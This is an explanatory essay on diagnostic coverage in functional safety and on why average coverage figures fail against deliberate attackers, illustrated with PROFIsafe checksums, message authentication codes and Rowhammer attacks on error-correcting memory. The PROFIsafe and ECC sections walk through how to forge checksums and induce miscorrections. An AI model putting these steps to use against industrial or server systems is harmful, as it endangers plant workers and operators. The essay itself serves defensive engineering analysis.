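# Diagnostic coverage claims against a deliberate attacker

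## What diagnostic coverage measures and what a deliberate attacker changes

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems whose safety depends on electronics working correctly, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant or the airbag of a car. Because electronic parts fail, engineers add safety mechanisms, which are technical measures that detect or control faults so that the system stays safe. For example, a memory chip may carry extra bits that reveal a corrupted word, or two processors may run the same program while a circuit compares their results. Each mechanism contains a detector that decides whether a message, memory word, measurement or input is acceptable. No detector catches every fault, so engineers use diagnostic coverage to describe the fraction of the dangerous failure rate that a safety mechanism detects, under an assumed distribution of faults.

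Diagnostic coverage assumes a distribution of faults that a deliberate attacker need not follow. Heat, wear and radiation produce faults independently of the detector, so engineers can estimate how often each kind occurs and how many the detector will catch. An attacker who knows the detector can search for the faults it misses and produce only those. A mechanism with 99 per cent coverage might therefore catch all of the attacks or none of them, and engineers can't tell which from the coverage figure.

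### Dangerous failures and their causes

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the field's generic standard, IEC 61508, in seven parts. ISO 26262 is the corresponding standard for road vehicles. As reproduced in *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014), ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, and a failure as the end of that element's ability to perform its function as required. For example, a memory cell stuck at zero is a fault, and if it makes the brake controller stop responding, the controller has failed.

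IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1999), the final draft of the first edition of IEC 61508's hardware part, classifies failures by consequence. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety system unable to function or otherwise compromises its integrity, and safe if it does not, even if it shuts the plant down needlessly. Analysts classify failures as if there were no diagnostics, so a dangerous failure still counts as dangerous when a detector would catch it.

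Failures also differ by cause. A random hardware failure, typically caused by ageing or physical stress, occurs at an unpredictable time that follows a probability distribution. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a certain cause and can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation. The usual example is a software error, which makes every unit that contains it fail in the same way whenever the triggering conditions arise.

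Of the two, only random failures suit probability calculations. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* explains that this is because the failure rate across many chips may be predictable, even though nobody knows when a given chip will fail. The second edition of the standard's definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". IEC instead sets rules for avoiding and controlling such faults, and lets a developer who has met all the requirements claim the target figure.

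### From failure rates to a coverage figure

To calculate coverage, IEC requires a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways in which each component can fail and what each failure does to the system. The analyst marks every failure mode as safe or dangerous, attaches a rate to it, estimates what share of the dangerous failures the diagnostic tests will reveal, and adds up the rates over the subsystem. With λD for the rate of dangerous failures and λDD for the rate of those that the tests detect, diagnostic coverage (DC) is

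DC = ΣλDD / ΣλD

The rate of undetected dangerous failures, λDU, equals (1 − DC) × λD, where DC is diagnostic coverage and λD is the total rate of dangerous failures. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) uses this split to model safety systems. If a subsystem has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, a mechanism with 99 per cent coverage detects 99 of them and leaves 1 undetected. At 90 per cent coverage it would leave 10, and at 60 per cent it would leave 40. One failure per billion hours is also the lowest dangerous failure rate that IEC lets anyone claim for a single system in continuous operation, so the last few percentage points of coverage can decide whether a design meets its target. The benefit of detecting the other 99 failures depends on the system reaching a safe state after the alarm.

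IEC defines low, medium and high diagnostic coverage as 60, 90 and 99 per cent. For each level, it lists the faults that the diagnostics must at least detect, and the higher levels have longer lists.

| Component | Low (60 per cent) | Medium (90 per cent) | High (99 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Signal stuck at one value | Stuck, open or shorted lines; drift and oscillation | As for medium |
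| Variable memory | Data or addresses stuck at one value | Stuck, open or shorted lines; in large memories also bits that flip spontaneously | As for medium, plus cells that disturb each other and wrong, missing or multiple addressing |
| Communication | Wrong data or addresses; no transmission | All faults that affect data in the memory; wrong addresses; wrong timing; wrong sequence | As for medium |

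IEC also caps the coverage that a designer may claim for each technique. For variable memory, the cap is low for a single parity bit and high for a Hamming-type error-correcting code. For fixed memory, it is medium for an 8-bit signature and high for a 16-bit signature. Designers may use other techniques if they provide supporting evidence. If the required coverage is 90 per cent or more, they must carry out fault insertion testing, in which engineers introduce faults and count how many the diagnostics find.

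Some of the caps carry conditions that show the committee was thinking of hardware that nobody interferes with. Sending every message twice can qualify for high coverage, with the note that it is "effective only against transient faults", but an attacker can send the same false message twice. A comparator qualifies for high coverage if most failures tend in a safe direction.

### The single-point fault metric in ISO 26262

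Car makers use a similar formula. The standard defines diagnostic coverage as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control, according to the glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*. That proportion is an input to the single-point fault metric, which Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes as the likelihood-weighted percentage of potential single defects that a circuit can tolerate.

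Two kinds of fault count against the metric. A single-point fault sits in a part that has no safety mechanism and leads directly to a dangerous outcome. A residual fault sits in a part that does have one, and belongs to the portion that the mechanism misses. Writing λSPF and λRF for the two rates and λ for the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (ΣλSPF + ΣλRF) / Σλ

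Coverage affects the metric through λRF, the residual fault rate. Suppose a chip has 400 faults per billion hours, of which 100 could directly cause a dangerous outcome, and a mechanism covers 99 per cent of those 100. That leaves one residual fault per billion hours, so the metric is 1 − 1/400, or 99.75 per cent. If the designer adds an unmonitored part with 5 dangerous faults per billion hours, the metric drops to 1 − 6/405, or about 98.5 per cent.

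Modellers treat these percentages as inputs. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), a study of architectures for automated driving, assumes mechanisms that cover 99 per cent of faults at ASIL D, the most demanding automotive safety integrity level, 90 per cent at ASIL B and 60 per cent for hardware with no such level. The paper warns that its failure rates are illustrative. One variant combines a platform that has ten times the usual failure rate with a mechanism that covers 99.9 per cent of faults. It has ten times as many faults as the ASIL D case but misses one tenth as large a share of them, so the rate of undetected faults is the same. This trade is sound if faults occur at random, but an attacker chooses which faults to cause, so missing a smaller share need not mean fewer successful attacks.

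### Coverage as an average

The formula has a second reading. In *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017), on electronics for space, coverage is a conditional probability: the chance that the system detects a fault, given that a fault exists. Rausand allows the same interpretation. It follows directly from the sums. If failure mode number i has the rate λi, and the tests detect it with probability di, then

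DC = Σ (λi / ΣλD) × di

Diagnostic coverage is an average weighted by the relative frequency of each failure mode. A detector can therefore entirely miss a mode that almost never occurs and still have 99 per cent coverage.

Those weights come from component data and field experience, and the metric is meaningful only for failures that have them. IEC therefore uses diagnostic coverage in one calculation, the probability of random hardware failures. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the same premise in automotive hardware analysis, which assumes that faults occur infrequently and at random. In IEC 61508, "worst-case testing" means checking that the safety functions still work under combinations of boundary values found in real operating conditions, and no tester acts as an attacker.

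A deliberate attack has no natural failure rate to weight it by. It resembles a systematic failure in that the same cause produces the same result every time, but the cause is a person who can examine the detector before acting.

Detectors for machine learning raise a separate difficulty even without an attacker. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the monitors that engineers attach to the models cars and drones use to interpret camera images, and treats these monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms. Crediting such a monitor with, say, 90 per cent coverage extends the hardware measure by analogy. A model can misread a picture while the camera, memory and processor all work perfectly, so there is no hardware failure rate for the percentage to multiply. The percentage comes from a set of test images and describes the monitor's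 performance on that set.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe a related problem with a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They argue that most faults have no direct counterpart among the possible inputs, so they use the term "data threats" for inputs that could make the model fail. They add that some data threats do no harm and that some failures come from faults no input can represent. It is also hard to decide which inputs to count in the denominator of diagnostic coverage. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the model's training data, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that unusual inputs can be harmless and familiar ones can be dangerous. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the unusual images in a test therefore does not have 99 per cent coverage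 of dangerous inputs. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft third edition of the definitions, adds terms for artificial intelligence, but these do not supply a failure rate for images.

The analogy remains useful if whoever claims a figure also states which inputs count as dangerous and how often each is supposed to occur.

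### Average and worst-case coverage

Let X be the set of dangerous faults or inputs, p(x) the assumed probability that a given member x is the one that occurs, and d(x) the probability that the detector catches x when it does. Then

average coverage = Σ p(x) × d(x), over all x in X

Diagnostic coverage in the IEC sense is average coverage with p taken from failure rates. An attacker replaces p with a choice. That choice has limits, because few attackers can produce every dangerous fault; some faults need physical access, a laser or a password. Call the dangerous faults or inputs that a given attacker can actually produce the reachable attack set, A. Then

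worst-case coverage = the minimum of d(x), over all x in A

The second formula depends on the attacker, through A, instead of on the distribution p. A worst-case figure is therefore meaningless without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows and wants, and what they can access and change.

Most detectors in safety engineering are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same verdict, so d(x) is either 0 or 1. The detector's blind region, B, is the set of dangerous faults or inputs that it accepts, those with d(x) = 0. If A and B share any members, however few, the minimum is 0. If they share none, every attack within reach has d(x) = 1 and the minimum is 1. A deterministic detector therefore cannot have a worst-case coverage of 60 or 99 per cent.

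Engineers can get from 0 to 1 in two ways. They can improve the detector until its blind region contains nothing the attacker can produce, or they can limit what the attacker can produce, for example with a lock or a cryptographic key, until none of it falls in the blind region. The second way may require no change to the detector.

Experiments nevertheless report detection rates of 30 or 70 per cent under attack. One possible explanation is that the detector uses chance, for example by picking a check at random for each message. A secret has much the same effect, because an attacker who does not know the key or threshold cannot be sure of the verdict, even if the detector computes it deterministically. But an attacker may learn a fixed secret through a leak or repeated trials, whereas knowing one random draw does not help with the next attempt.

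Averaging over starting inputs can also give a worst-case coverage between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker must start with a given photograph and can change it only slightly. Each photograph s then has its own reachable attack set A(s), and a deterministic detector's worst-case coverage for that photograph is either 0 or 1. If 70 out of 100 photographs have no harmful alteration that gets past the detector, the average worst-case coverage is 70 per cent, which is one minus what classifier researchers call robust risk. The attacker still succeeds every time with the other 30. If the attacker can also choose the photograph, worst-case coverage falls to 0.

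### A toy case

Suppose a system has 1,000 dangerous inputs, all equally likely, and a deterministic detector that catches 990 of them. Average coverage is 99 per cent. An attacker who picks among the other ten gets through every time, so worst-case coverage is 0. Improving the detector to catch 999 raises the average to 99.9 per cent but leaves the worst case at 0. Suppose instead that the attacker can produce only 50 of the 1,000 inputs, because the rest require access to a locked cabinet, and that the original detector catches all 50. Worst-case coverage is then 100 per cent.

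The attacker still has to find the ten inputs that the detector misses. Someone who tries inputs blindly, never repeating one, needs 91 tries on average to hit one of them, and the detector raises an alarm at each earlier try. If the plant's operators react to the first alarm, this attacker's chance of success is 1 in 100, so the average figure is quite a good guide. It is no longer a good guide when the attacker owns a copy of the detector and can run the search at home, where the alarms alert nobody. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the detector an adaptive attack, and for products on general sale, that knowledge may cost no more than the product.

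A second detector can help. Suppose detector 1 misses only inputs 1 to 10, detector 2 misses only inputs 11 to 20, and the attacker can produce all 20. If the system picks one detector at random for each input, with equal odds, detector 2 catches input 5 half the time, and detector 1 catches input 15 half the time. Worst-case coverage is therefore 50 per cent. Uneven odds would lower it, because the attacker would choose inputs missed by the detector that runs more often. If the system runs both detectors and rejects whatever either one rejects, no attack gets through.

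| Arrangement | Average coverage | Worst-case coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 alone | 99 per cent | 0 |
| One of the two at random, disjoint blind regions | 99 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Both together, disjoint blind regions | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| One of the two at random, one missed input in common | 99 per cent | 0 |
| Both together, one missed input in common | 99.9 per cent | 0 |

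Running both detectors is usually better than choosing one at random, but it takes twice the computation and produces more false alarms. If each detector wrongly rejects 1 per cent of harmless inputs, the pair may reject up to 2 per cent. Random choice avoids the double computation but protects only if the attacker commits to an input before the draw and cannot observe the outcome. Its protection also weakens over repeated attempts. If getting caught has no consequences, an attacker with a 50 per cent chance of success on each try has an 87.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

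The last two rows are the most worrying in practice. A single shared input lowers the pair's average coverage by 0.1 percentage points and its worst-case coverage to zero. Reliability engineers have long known that supposedly separate protections can fail together. Rausand counts two layers of protection as independent only if someone can demonstrate that they have no potential for common cause failures, and the model in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* includes factors for the share of failures that have a common cause. Those factors are also averages over faults that nobody chose, whereas an attacker who can reach the common cause, such as a shared power supply or clock, will use it every time.

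Blind regions can also overlap for other reasons. Two detectors that read the same sensor will both accept a plausible false measurement. A check that compares two channels misses a change that affects both in the same way, and two machine-learning monitors trained on similar data may miss the same inputs. Statistical independence is hard to establish, and even that would not be enough to stop an attacker. Two independent detectors that each miss 1 per cent of dangerous inputs together miss 0.01 per cent, which is an excellent result against random faults. But among ten million dangerous inputs, that still leaves about a thousand for the attacker to find, and when the inputs are camera images, there are too many to list to check that the overlap is empty.

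### Two open questions

The definitions alone can't establish whether coverage against a deliberate attack is near zero in practice, because the toy case allows 0, 50 and 100 per cent with hardly any change to the equipment. That requires evidence about particular detectors and what particular attackers could reach. Where coverage turns out to be high, it would also help to know whether the detector itself or something around it, such as a key or a locked door, kept the attack set separate from the blind region.

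Another question is whether the metric can include attacks, or whether engineers must argue security separately. The calculation that turned 100 failures into 1 needed a starting failure rate and a detection share that stays the same regardless of who or what causes the fault. A decision to attack has no physical failure rate, and the detection share depends on what the attacker knows. That seems to rule out applying the formula unchanged to attacks. It leaves open whether a different number, perhaps worst-case coverage under a stated threat model, could be used alongside the old one in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

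## A checksum on safety messages: PROFIsafe

PROFIsafe is a protocol for sending safety messages, such as the signal from an emergency stop button, over ordinary factory networks. It detects errors mainly with a checksum whose formula is public, so anyone can work out exactly which errors it misses. The industry association PROFIBUS & PROFINET International maintains the protocol, which dates from 1999. According to the association's 2016 brochure, *PROFIsafe System Description*, companies had by then installed more than 5 million PROFIsafe nodes.

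### Four checks on each message

PROFIsafe's designers treated the network as a "black channel". They did not rely on any error detection in the cables, switches and radio links between two safety devices, and put all the checks in the devices at either end. Manufacturers therefore don't need a safety assessment for the network equipment.

A safety controller and a device, such as a laser scanner or a motor drive, exchange messages in a continuous cycle. A message can be lost, repeated, delayed, reordered, corrupted or delivered to the wrong device. Both ends keep a running number to catch messages that are missing or out of order. The designers chose a 32-bit number because switches can store messages; one bit would have sufficed on a simple link. Each end generates the number separately instead of transmitting it, and control bits in the messages keep the two in step. A watchdog timer in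 the device restarts whenever a message with the next number arrives. If the timer runs out, the device starts a safe reaction, such as stopping a drive. Each connection also has a codename, an address unique within the network, which exposes misdirected messages.

The fourth measure is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a checksum that the sender attaches and the receiver recalculates. The calculation includes the running number and the codename, so a message with intact data still fails the check if it comes from another connection or was sent at another time. If the check fails, the controller goes into a safe state and replaces the process values with fail-safe ones, normally zeros that cut the power. The machine usually stays stopped until an operator acknowledges the error.

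### The error budget

IEC 61508 limits the dangerous failures of a whole safety function, from sensor to actuator. At safety integrity level 3 (SIL 3), the highest level PROFIsafe supports, the limit is 10⁻⁷ an hour, or one failure in 10 million hours. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe the solution*, which describes an earlier version of the protocol, gives transmission 1 per cent of that:

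0.01 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour

The other 99 per cent is left for sensors, logic and actuators. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, undetected corrupted messages would cause a dangerous failure about once in 114,000 years of continuous operation.

The rate of undetected errors equals the rate at which corrupted messages arrive, multiplied by the share of them that the checksum misses. If a 32-bit checksum misses one corrupted message in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, the limit of 10⁻⁹ undetected errors an hour allows roughly four corrupted messages an hour. A 24-bit checksum, which misses one in 16.8 million, allows only one every 60 hours. Stopping the machine after a detected error helps keep the number of corrupted messages low. The association guarantees the 10⁻⁹ limit on any black channel and approves the protocol for channels that corrupt up to one bit in 100.

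### Random errors and chosen errors

A CRC treats the bits of a message as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial called the generator, and uses the remainder as the checksum. The calculation is linear, which means that each data bit makes its own fixed contribution to the checksum, whatever the other bits are. Suppose a message has four data bits and a three-bit checksum, with the generator x³ + x + 1. The contributions are then:

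| Data bit set to 1 | Contribution to the checksum |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 101 |
| 0100 | 111 |
| 0010 | 110 |
| 0001 | 011 |

The checksum is the sum of the contributions, added bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. For example, the data 1010 have the checksum 101 + 110 = 011.

Noise can corrupt these seven bits in 127 ways, and 15 of them turn one valid message into another. If all 127 are equally likely, the checksum misses 11.8 per cent of errors, close to 2⁻³, or 12.5 per cent. In general, an n-bit checksum misses about 2⁻ⁿ of evenly distributed errors. It often misses a smaller share of real errors, because noise tends to flip only a few bits and a good generator catches all such small errors. The toy checksum catches every error of one or two bits. If each bit has an independent 1 in 100 chance of flipping, its three check bits miss about one corrupted message in 10,000, an average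 coverage of 99.99 per cent.

Suppose the four data bits set a speed limit, and the sender transmits a limit of 2 as 0010 with the checksum 110. An attacker on the line wants a limit of 10, which is 1010. The attacker flips the first data bit and adds that bit's contribution, 101, to the checksum. The result is 110 + 101 = 011, the valid checksum for 1010. The altered message always passes the check, so worst-case coverage is zero. A longer checksum doesn't prevent this, because its table of contributions is also public.

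Including the running number and the codename in the checksum doesn't help against this change. Suppose these hidden inputs contribute 100. The sender then transmits 110 + 100 = 010, and the attacker again adds 101, making 111. The receiver calculates 011 for the altered data, adds the hidden 100 and also gets 111. The attacker passes the check without learning the hidden inputs, because they contribute the same amount before and after the change.

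The association reports a mathematical proof that PROFIsafe works correctly even with more than two independent errors. An attacker's changes to the data and the checksum are not independent, because the attacker calculates one from the other.

### An undetected attack

The weakness can be exploited in practice. In *On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control*, Åkerberg (2009) explored attacks on PROFIsafe and on PROFINET IO, the factory network that carries it, and took control of safety-critical nodes. The attack on PROFIsafe changed the safety-related process data, and none of the protocol's safety measures detected it. None of the inputs to the checksum is a cryptographic secret, so an attacker who works them out can calculate a valid checksum for an entirely new message without relying on linearity.

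According to the protocol's documentation, PROFIsafe networks must always sit inside security zones, which are closed networks whose only outside connections run through gates with firewalls and encrypted tunnels. On this view, the checksum only has to deal with noise because the zone deals with attackers, so an experiment that starts inside the zone assumes that the system's security has already been defeated.

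The division of labour is coherent, because if no attacker can alter a message, the checksum's blind region matters only for noise. But the budget of 10⁻⁹ an hour then depends on a barrier that has no failure rate in the calculation. Åkerberg objected that process automation had no other protection for safety messages once an attacker got past the perimeter. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International later conceded part of this. Its *Security Extensions for PROFINET* (2019) describes insiders as a growing risk and isolation as only partly effective against them. It adds that newer plants connect all their components through one uniform network, so an intruder can reach each device directly.

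The two documents also use the word "authenticity" differently. In the 2016 brochure, a codename verifies a message's authenticity, although a codename is only an address, which anyone can copy. In the 2019 document, authenticity requires a counterfeit-proof digital identity.

Later versions of PROFIsafe strengthened the checks against accidents. The earlier version used a 24-bit counter, with a 24-bit checksum for messages of up to 12 bytes and a 32-bit one for messages of up to 123 bytes. The 2016 brochure describes a 32-bit checksum throughout and a pseudorandom sequence in place of the counter. The sequence starts from a different value on each connection, so a misrouted message is less likely to carry a number that the receiver expects. However, the starting value comes from the codename, so the sequence doesn't depend on a secret key. The current standard for the protocol, IEC's *Industrial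 communication networks* (2021), covers the relationship between functional safety and security in a separate clause from the probabilistic considerations.

### A checksum with a secret key

The fix is to make the contributions secret. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag calculated from the message and a key, and only someone with the same key can check it. Cryptographers consider a MAC secure if an attacker who can obtain valid tags for any messages they choose has no feasible strategy with more than a negligible chance of producing a valid tag for a new message.

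A toy version uses the remainders after division by 11. The key consists of two secret numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 10, and the tag for a message m is

tag = a × m + b (remainder after division by 11)

If a = 3 and b = 5, the message 2 has the tag 0, because 3 × 2 + 5 = 11. An attacker who sees the message and its tag wants to replace the 2 with a 10. The message increases by 8, so the tag must increase by 8 × a. The attacker doesn't know a, and the tag they have seen rules out none of the 11 possible values of a, because for each one some b would have produced the same tag. Each value of a gives the new message a different tag, so any guess has a 1 in 11 chance of being right. The same holds for any other replacement message.

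This tag changes in proportion to the message, just as a CRC does. The protection comes from the attacker not knowing the factor.

The toy key is secure for only one message, because a second message with the same a and b gives the attacker two equations for two unknowns. Practical codes therefore use a fresh b for each message, which both ends derive from a long-term key and a counter. AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, two widely used encryption methods, extend the idea to long messages. Their bounds assume that the attacker can't break the underlying cipher and that no counter value is used twice with the same key.

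### How long a tag lasts

With an ideal n-bit tag, each guess has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of success, so an attacker making independent guesses needs 2ⁿ of them on average. A rate of 1,000 guesses a second is plausible on a factory network. *Protecting PROFINET cyclic real time traffic* notes that high-speed motion control needs cycle times as short as 250 microseconds, or 4,000 messages a second.

| Tag length | Average time to a successful guess at 1,000 a second |
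|---|---|
| 24 bits | 4.7 hours |
| 32 bits | 50 days |
| 64 bits | 585 million years |

PROFIsafe's checksums use the first two lengths. Both are ample for detecting errors caused by noise, but if a key were added without lengthening the field, a determined attacker would need only hours or weeks to defeat the check.

At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker makes 3.6 million an hour, so a 64-bit tag lets through about 2 × 10⁻¹³ forgeries an hour, some 5,000 times fewer than the error budget allows. A 52-bit tag would just meet the budget. The fault calculation uses the rate at which noise corrupts messages, but this one uses the most guesses an attacker can send, and the designer can change that limit by changing how the receiver reacts. If every bad tag stops the machine and an operator needs ten minutes to restart it, forging a message takes about 320 years on average even with a 24-bit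 tag. The attacker could then stop production at will, which is bad for the plant but safe if stopping is harmless. If the receiver silently discards bad messages, the attacker can keep guessing at full speed.

The figures also assume that the key is secret. An attacker who has stolen it succeeds at the first attempt, whether the tag has 24 bits or 64. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a plant's key has leaked, that risk outweighs anything the plant could gain by lengthening a 64-bit tag. The chance of a leak depends on key storage, staff and suppliers, so it can't be estimated from component failure data.

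A valid authentication tag does not prove that a message is safe to act on. A controller that an attacker has reprogrammed will put correct tags on dangerous commands. An attacker can also record a genuine message and send it again, so the tag must cover a sequence number. If the attacker blocks messages altogether, the watchdog has to bring the machine to a safe state.

### Keys for PROFINET

Åkerberg proposed adding security modules to PROFINET IO and PROFIsafe. Each module is a layer between the network and the safety protocol, which treats it as part of the black channel. *On Safe and Secure Communication in Process Automation* (Åkerberg, 2011) presents a method for protecting messages end to end across mixed networks without major changes to existing standards.

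The association later took a similar route by adding cryptography to PROFINET itself. Its 2019 plan required that PROFIsafe remain usable without restriction, so plants can keep the old checksum for random faults and rely on the network's own protection against tampering. Walz, Niemann and colleagues, who helped develop the resulting design, describe its three security classes in *PROFINET Security*. Class 1 adds signatures to the files that describe each device and tightens some network settings, but leaves the messages without cryptographic protection. Class 2 protects the integrity of messages, so it is the lowest class that protects safety data against alteration. Class 3 also encrypts the regular process data and alarms.

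In Classes 2 and 3, the two ends prove their identities with certificates and agree on a shared key when they connect. The first request is sent unprotected because there is no key yet. The controller repeats it once protection is active, so the device can check whether anyone altered the original choice of cryptographic methods. Sequence counters then expose replayed messages.

Keys must be replaced as well as kept secret, because the counter must never overflow while the same key is in use, and the protection weakens as more data is sent under one key. Industrial connections may last for years without a break, so the design replaces keys without interrupting messages. The controller announces the change, the device confirms that it has calculated and installed the new key, and each direction then switches over separately. The announcements fit into a field that every protected message already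 carries, so the procedure adds no traffic.

Older plants benefit slowly. According to the 2019 plan, Classes 2 and 3 were expected to need more computing power, so a software update would not always be enough, and most plants were assumed to adopt them when replacing or extending equipment. Old and new components may share a network only if an attacker can't force the new ones into unsecured operation. In 2023, Walz and colleagues found no publicly available implementations to evaluate. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *Security* now describes a field test of whether equipment from different suppliers works together, with results due by the end of 2026.

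### Codes that need no shared key

A MAC requires both ends to share a secret. Robust codes and algebraic manipulation detection codes need no shared secret and still limit the chance of missing even the hardest error to detect, but they assume a weaker attacker, who must choose a change without first reading the stored or transmitted word.

In *New Class of Nonlinear Systematic Error Detecting Codes*, Karpovsky and Taubin (2004) replaced the linear check with a nonlinear one. With a linear code, a given error goes undetected either for all data or for none, so an attacker can pick one that always goes undetected. With a nonlinear check, whether an error is detected can depend on the data. In a fully robust code, no error goes undetected for every data value, and the designer can calculate the largest share of values for which any single error goes undetected.

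Suppose a system stores a number x from 0 to 10 with a check value, the remainder of x² after division by 11. An attacker adds 3 to the number, modulo 11, and leaves the check value alone. The change passes the check only if x is 4, because 4² = 16 and 7² = 49 both leave the remainder 5. Every other change to the number also passes for exactly one of the 11 values, whatever the attacker does to the check value. If all values are equally likely and the attacker doesn't know which one is present, the attacker's best chance of passing the check is 1 in 11.

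Both conditions cause problems for safety messages. An emergency stop circuit may send "not pressed" for months, so the attacker can guess the data without reading them and choose an error that passes the check every time for that value.

Algebraic manipulation detection codes solve this by adding a random number. Cramer, Dodis, Fehr and colleagues (2008) introduced them in *Detection of Algebraic Manipulation with Applications to Robust Secret Sharing and Fuzzy Extractors*. In a version that uses remainders after division by 11, the encoder draws a fresh random number r for the data s and stores s, r and the check value r³ + s × r. The attacker may know s, or even have chosen it. But to alter s undetected, the attacker must change the three numbers in a way that satisfies an equation in r of degree one or two. Such an equation has at most two solutions, so any given set of changes works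 for at most 2 of the 11 possible values of r. With 64-bit numbers, the chance of success falls to about 2⁻⁶³.

The bound no longer holds if the attacker can read r before choosing the change. On a factory network, someone who can intercept and rewrite a message can also read it, so neither family of codes would protect PROFIsafe. Both suit storage and circuits in which an attacker can disturb a value without seeing it.

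| Detector | Chance of missing the worst change | What the attacker must not know | What the attacker must not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | 1 | No secret protects it | Any message on the channel |
| MAC with an n-bit tag | About 2⁻ⁿ per attempt | The key | The devices at either end |
| Robust code (toy version) | 1 in 11 | The data | The data, or the whole stored word |
| Algebraic manipulation detection code (toy version) | 2 in 11 | The random number | The random number, or the whole stored word |

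## Error-correcting memory and lockstep processors under induced faults

IEC lets designers claim high coverage for error-correcting memory and lockstep processors. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that can detect and repair some errors. In a lockstep processor, two cores run the same program and a circuit compares the results. Both rely on some independence between errors. Designers expect memory bits to flip separately, so that a word rarely has more than one or two wrong bits, and they expect the two cores not to make the same error at the same moment.

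An attacker on a PROFIsafe network can write any message, but someone attacking a chip can produce only the faults that the chip's physics allows. These may not include any of the faults that the diagnostics miss.

### How a memory code corrects and miscorrects

The distance of a code is the smallest number of bits in which two valid words differ. A code with distance d can detect up to d − 1 flipped bits, or correct up to (d − 1)/2 of them, rounded down. The toy checksum in the PROFIsafe section, with four data bits and three check bits, has distance three. Adding an eighth bit that makes the number of ones even raises the distance to four. The decoder can then correct any single flip and detect any double flip, an arrangement called SECDED (single error correction, double error detection).

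Suppose the memory stores eight zeros. One of the nearest valid words is 1000 1011, which consists of the data 1000, the check bits 101 and a final 1. The table shows what happens as more bits flip to match that word.

| Bits flipped | Word read back | Flips away from 0000 0000 | Flips away from 1000 1011 | Decoder's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 0000 | 1 | 3 | Repairs the word |
| 2 | 1000 1000 | 2 | 2 | Reports an error it can't repair |
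| 3 | 1000 1010 | 3 | 1 | "Repairs" it to the wrong word |
| 4 | 1000 1011 | 4 | 0 | Accepts it as valid |

When three bits flip, the decoder flips a fourth and logs a routine repair. Engineers call this a miscorrection, and in this small code every triple flip causes one. If each bit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between reads, the decoder mishandles only about seven in every million corrupted words, but an attacker who can flip three chosen bits in a word can cause a miscorrection every time.

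### Rowhammer and the first attack on error-correcting memory

Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. A program that repeatedly opens the same rows can drain charge from neighbouring rows until bits there flip, even if those bits belong to another program. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer. Manufacturers have added circuits that look for frequently opened rows and recharge their neighbours, but attackers evade them by mixing in decoy accesses.

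Many people nevertheless considered error-correcting memory safe, because an attacker needed three flips in the right places and two seemed likely to occur first and crash the machine. VUSec, the security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, presented the first successful attack, *ECCploit*, in 2019. The group arranged the data so that only one bit at a time could flip. The memory repaired each flip, but reading a repaired word took measurably longer, so the delay revealed which bits were vulnerable. Once the group had found three suitable bits in one word, it flipped them together. The search took from about half an hour to a week, depending on the method. The experiments used DDR3 memory, which is now outdated.

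### ECC.fail

Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, extended the attack to servers with DDR4 memory, the next generation. They first measured how readily bits flip in 30 Hynix server memory modules made between 2017 and 2022. All 30 had flips under a laboratory controller, and 24 had them in an Intel server. The team switched error correction off for this survey, so the figure of 24 counts modules in which an attacker can flip bits, not modules on which the team defeated the code.

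The team then worked out the code in two generations of Intel server processors, Skylake and Cascade Lake, by recording the traffic between processor and memory. The code protects 512 data bits with 64 check bits and has distance four. Flipping any of 1,186 sets of four bits turns one valid word into another, which the code can't detect. But few attackers could use these sets, because every group of modules averaged at most 0.5 places per gigabyte where the right four bits would all flip.

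An easier method is to exploit the decoder, which can repair several errors at once if they all lie in the same memory chip, because whole chips sometimes fail. Suppose one of the 1,186 sets has two bits in chip A, one in chip B and one in chip C. The attacker flips only the bits in B and C. The word now differs from a wrong but valid word only in chip A, so the decoder treats chip A as faulty and flips the two bits there itself. Of the 1,186 sets, 275 span three chips like this. Nineteen of the 24 vulnerable modules belong to groups that averaged between about 3,100 and 8,500 places per gigabyte where the two necessary bits would flip. The other five averaged one or fewer.

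The design makes sense for accidental faults, because chip failures are common enough to plan for and two stray flips in exactly these positions are very unlikely. But the feature that copes with failed chips makes the attacker's task easier. An ordinary SECDED decoder would have reported the two flips, and the attacker would have needed a third.

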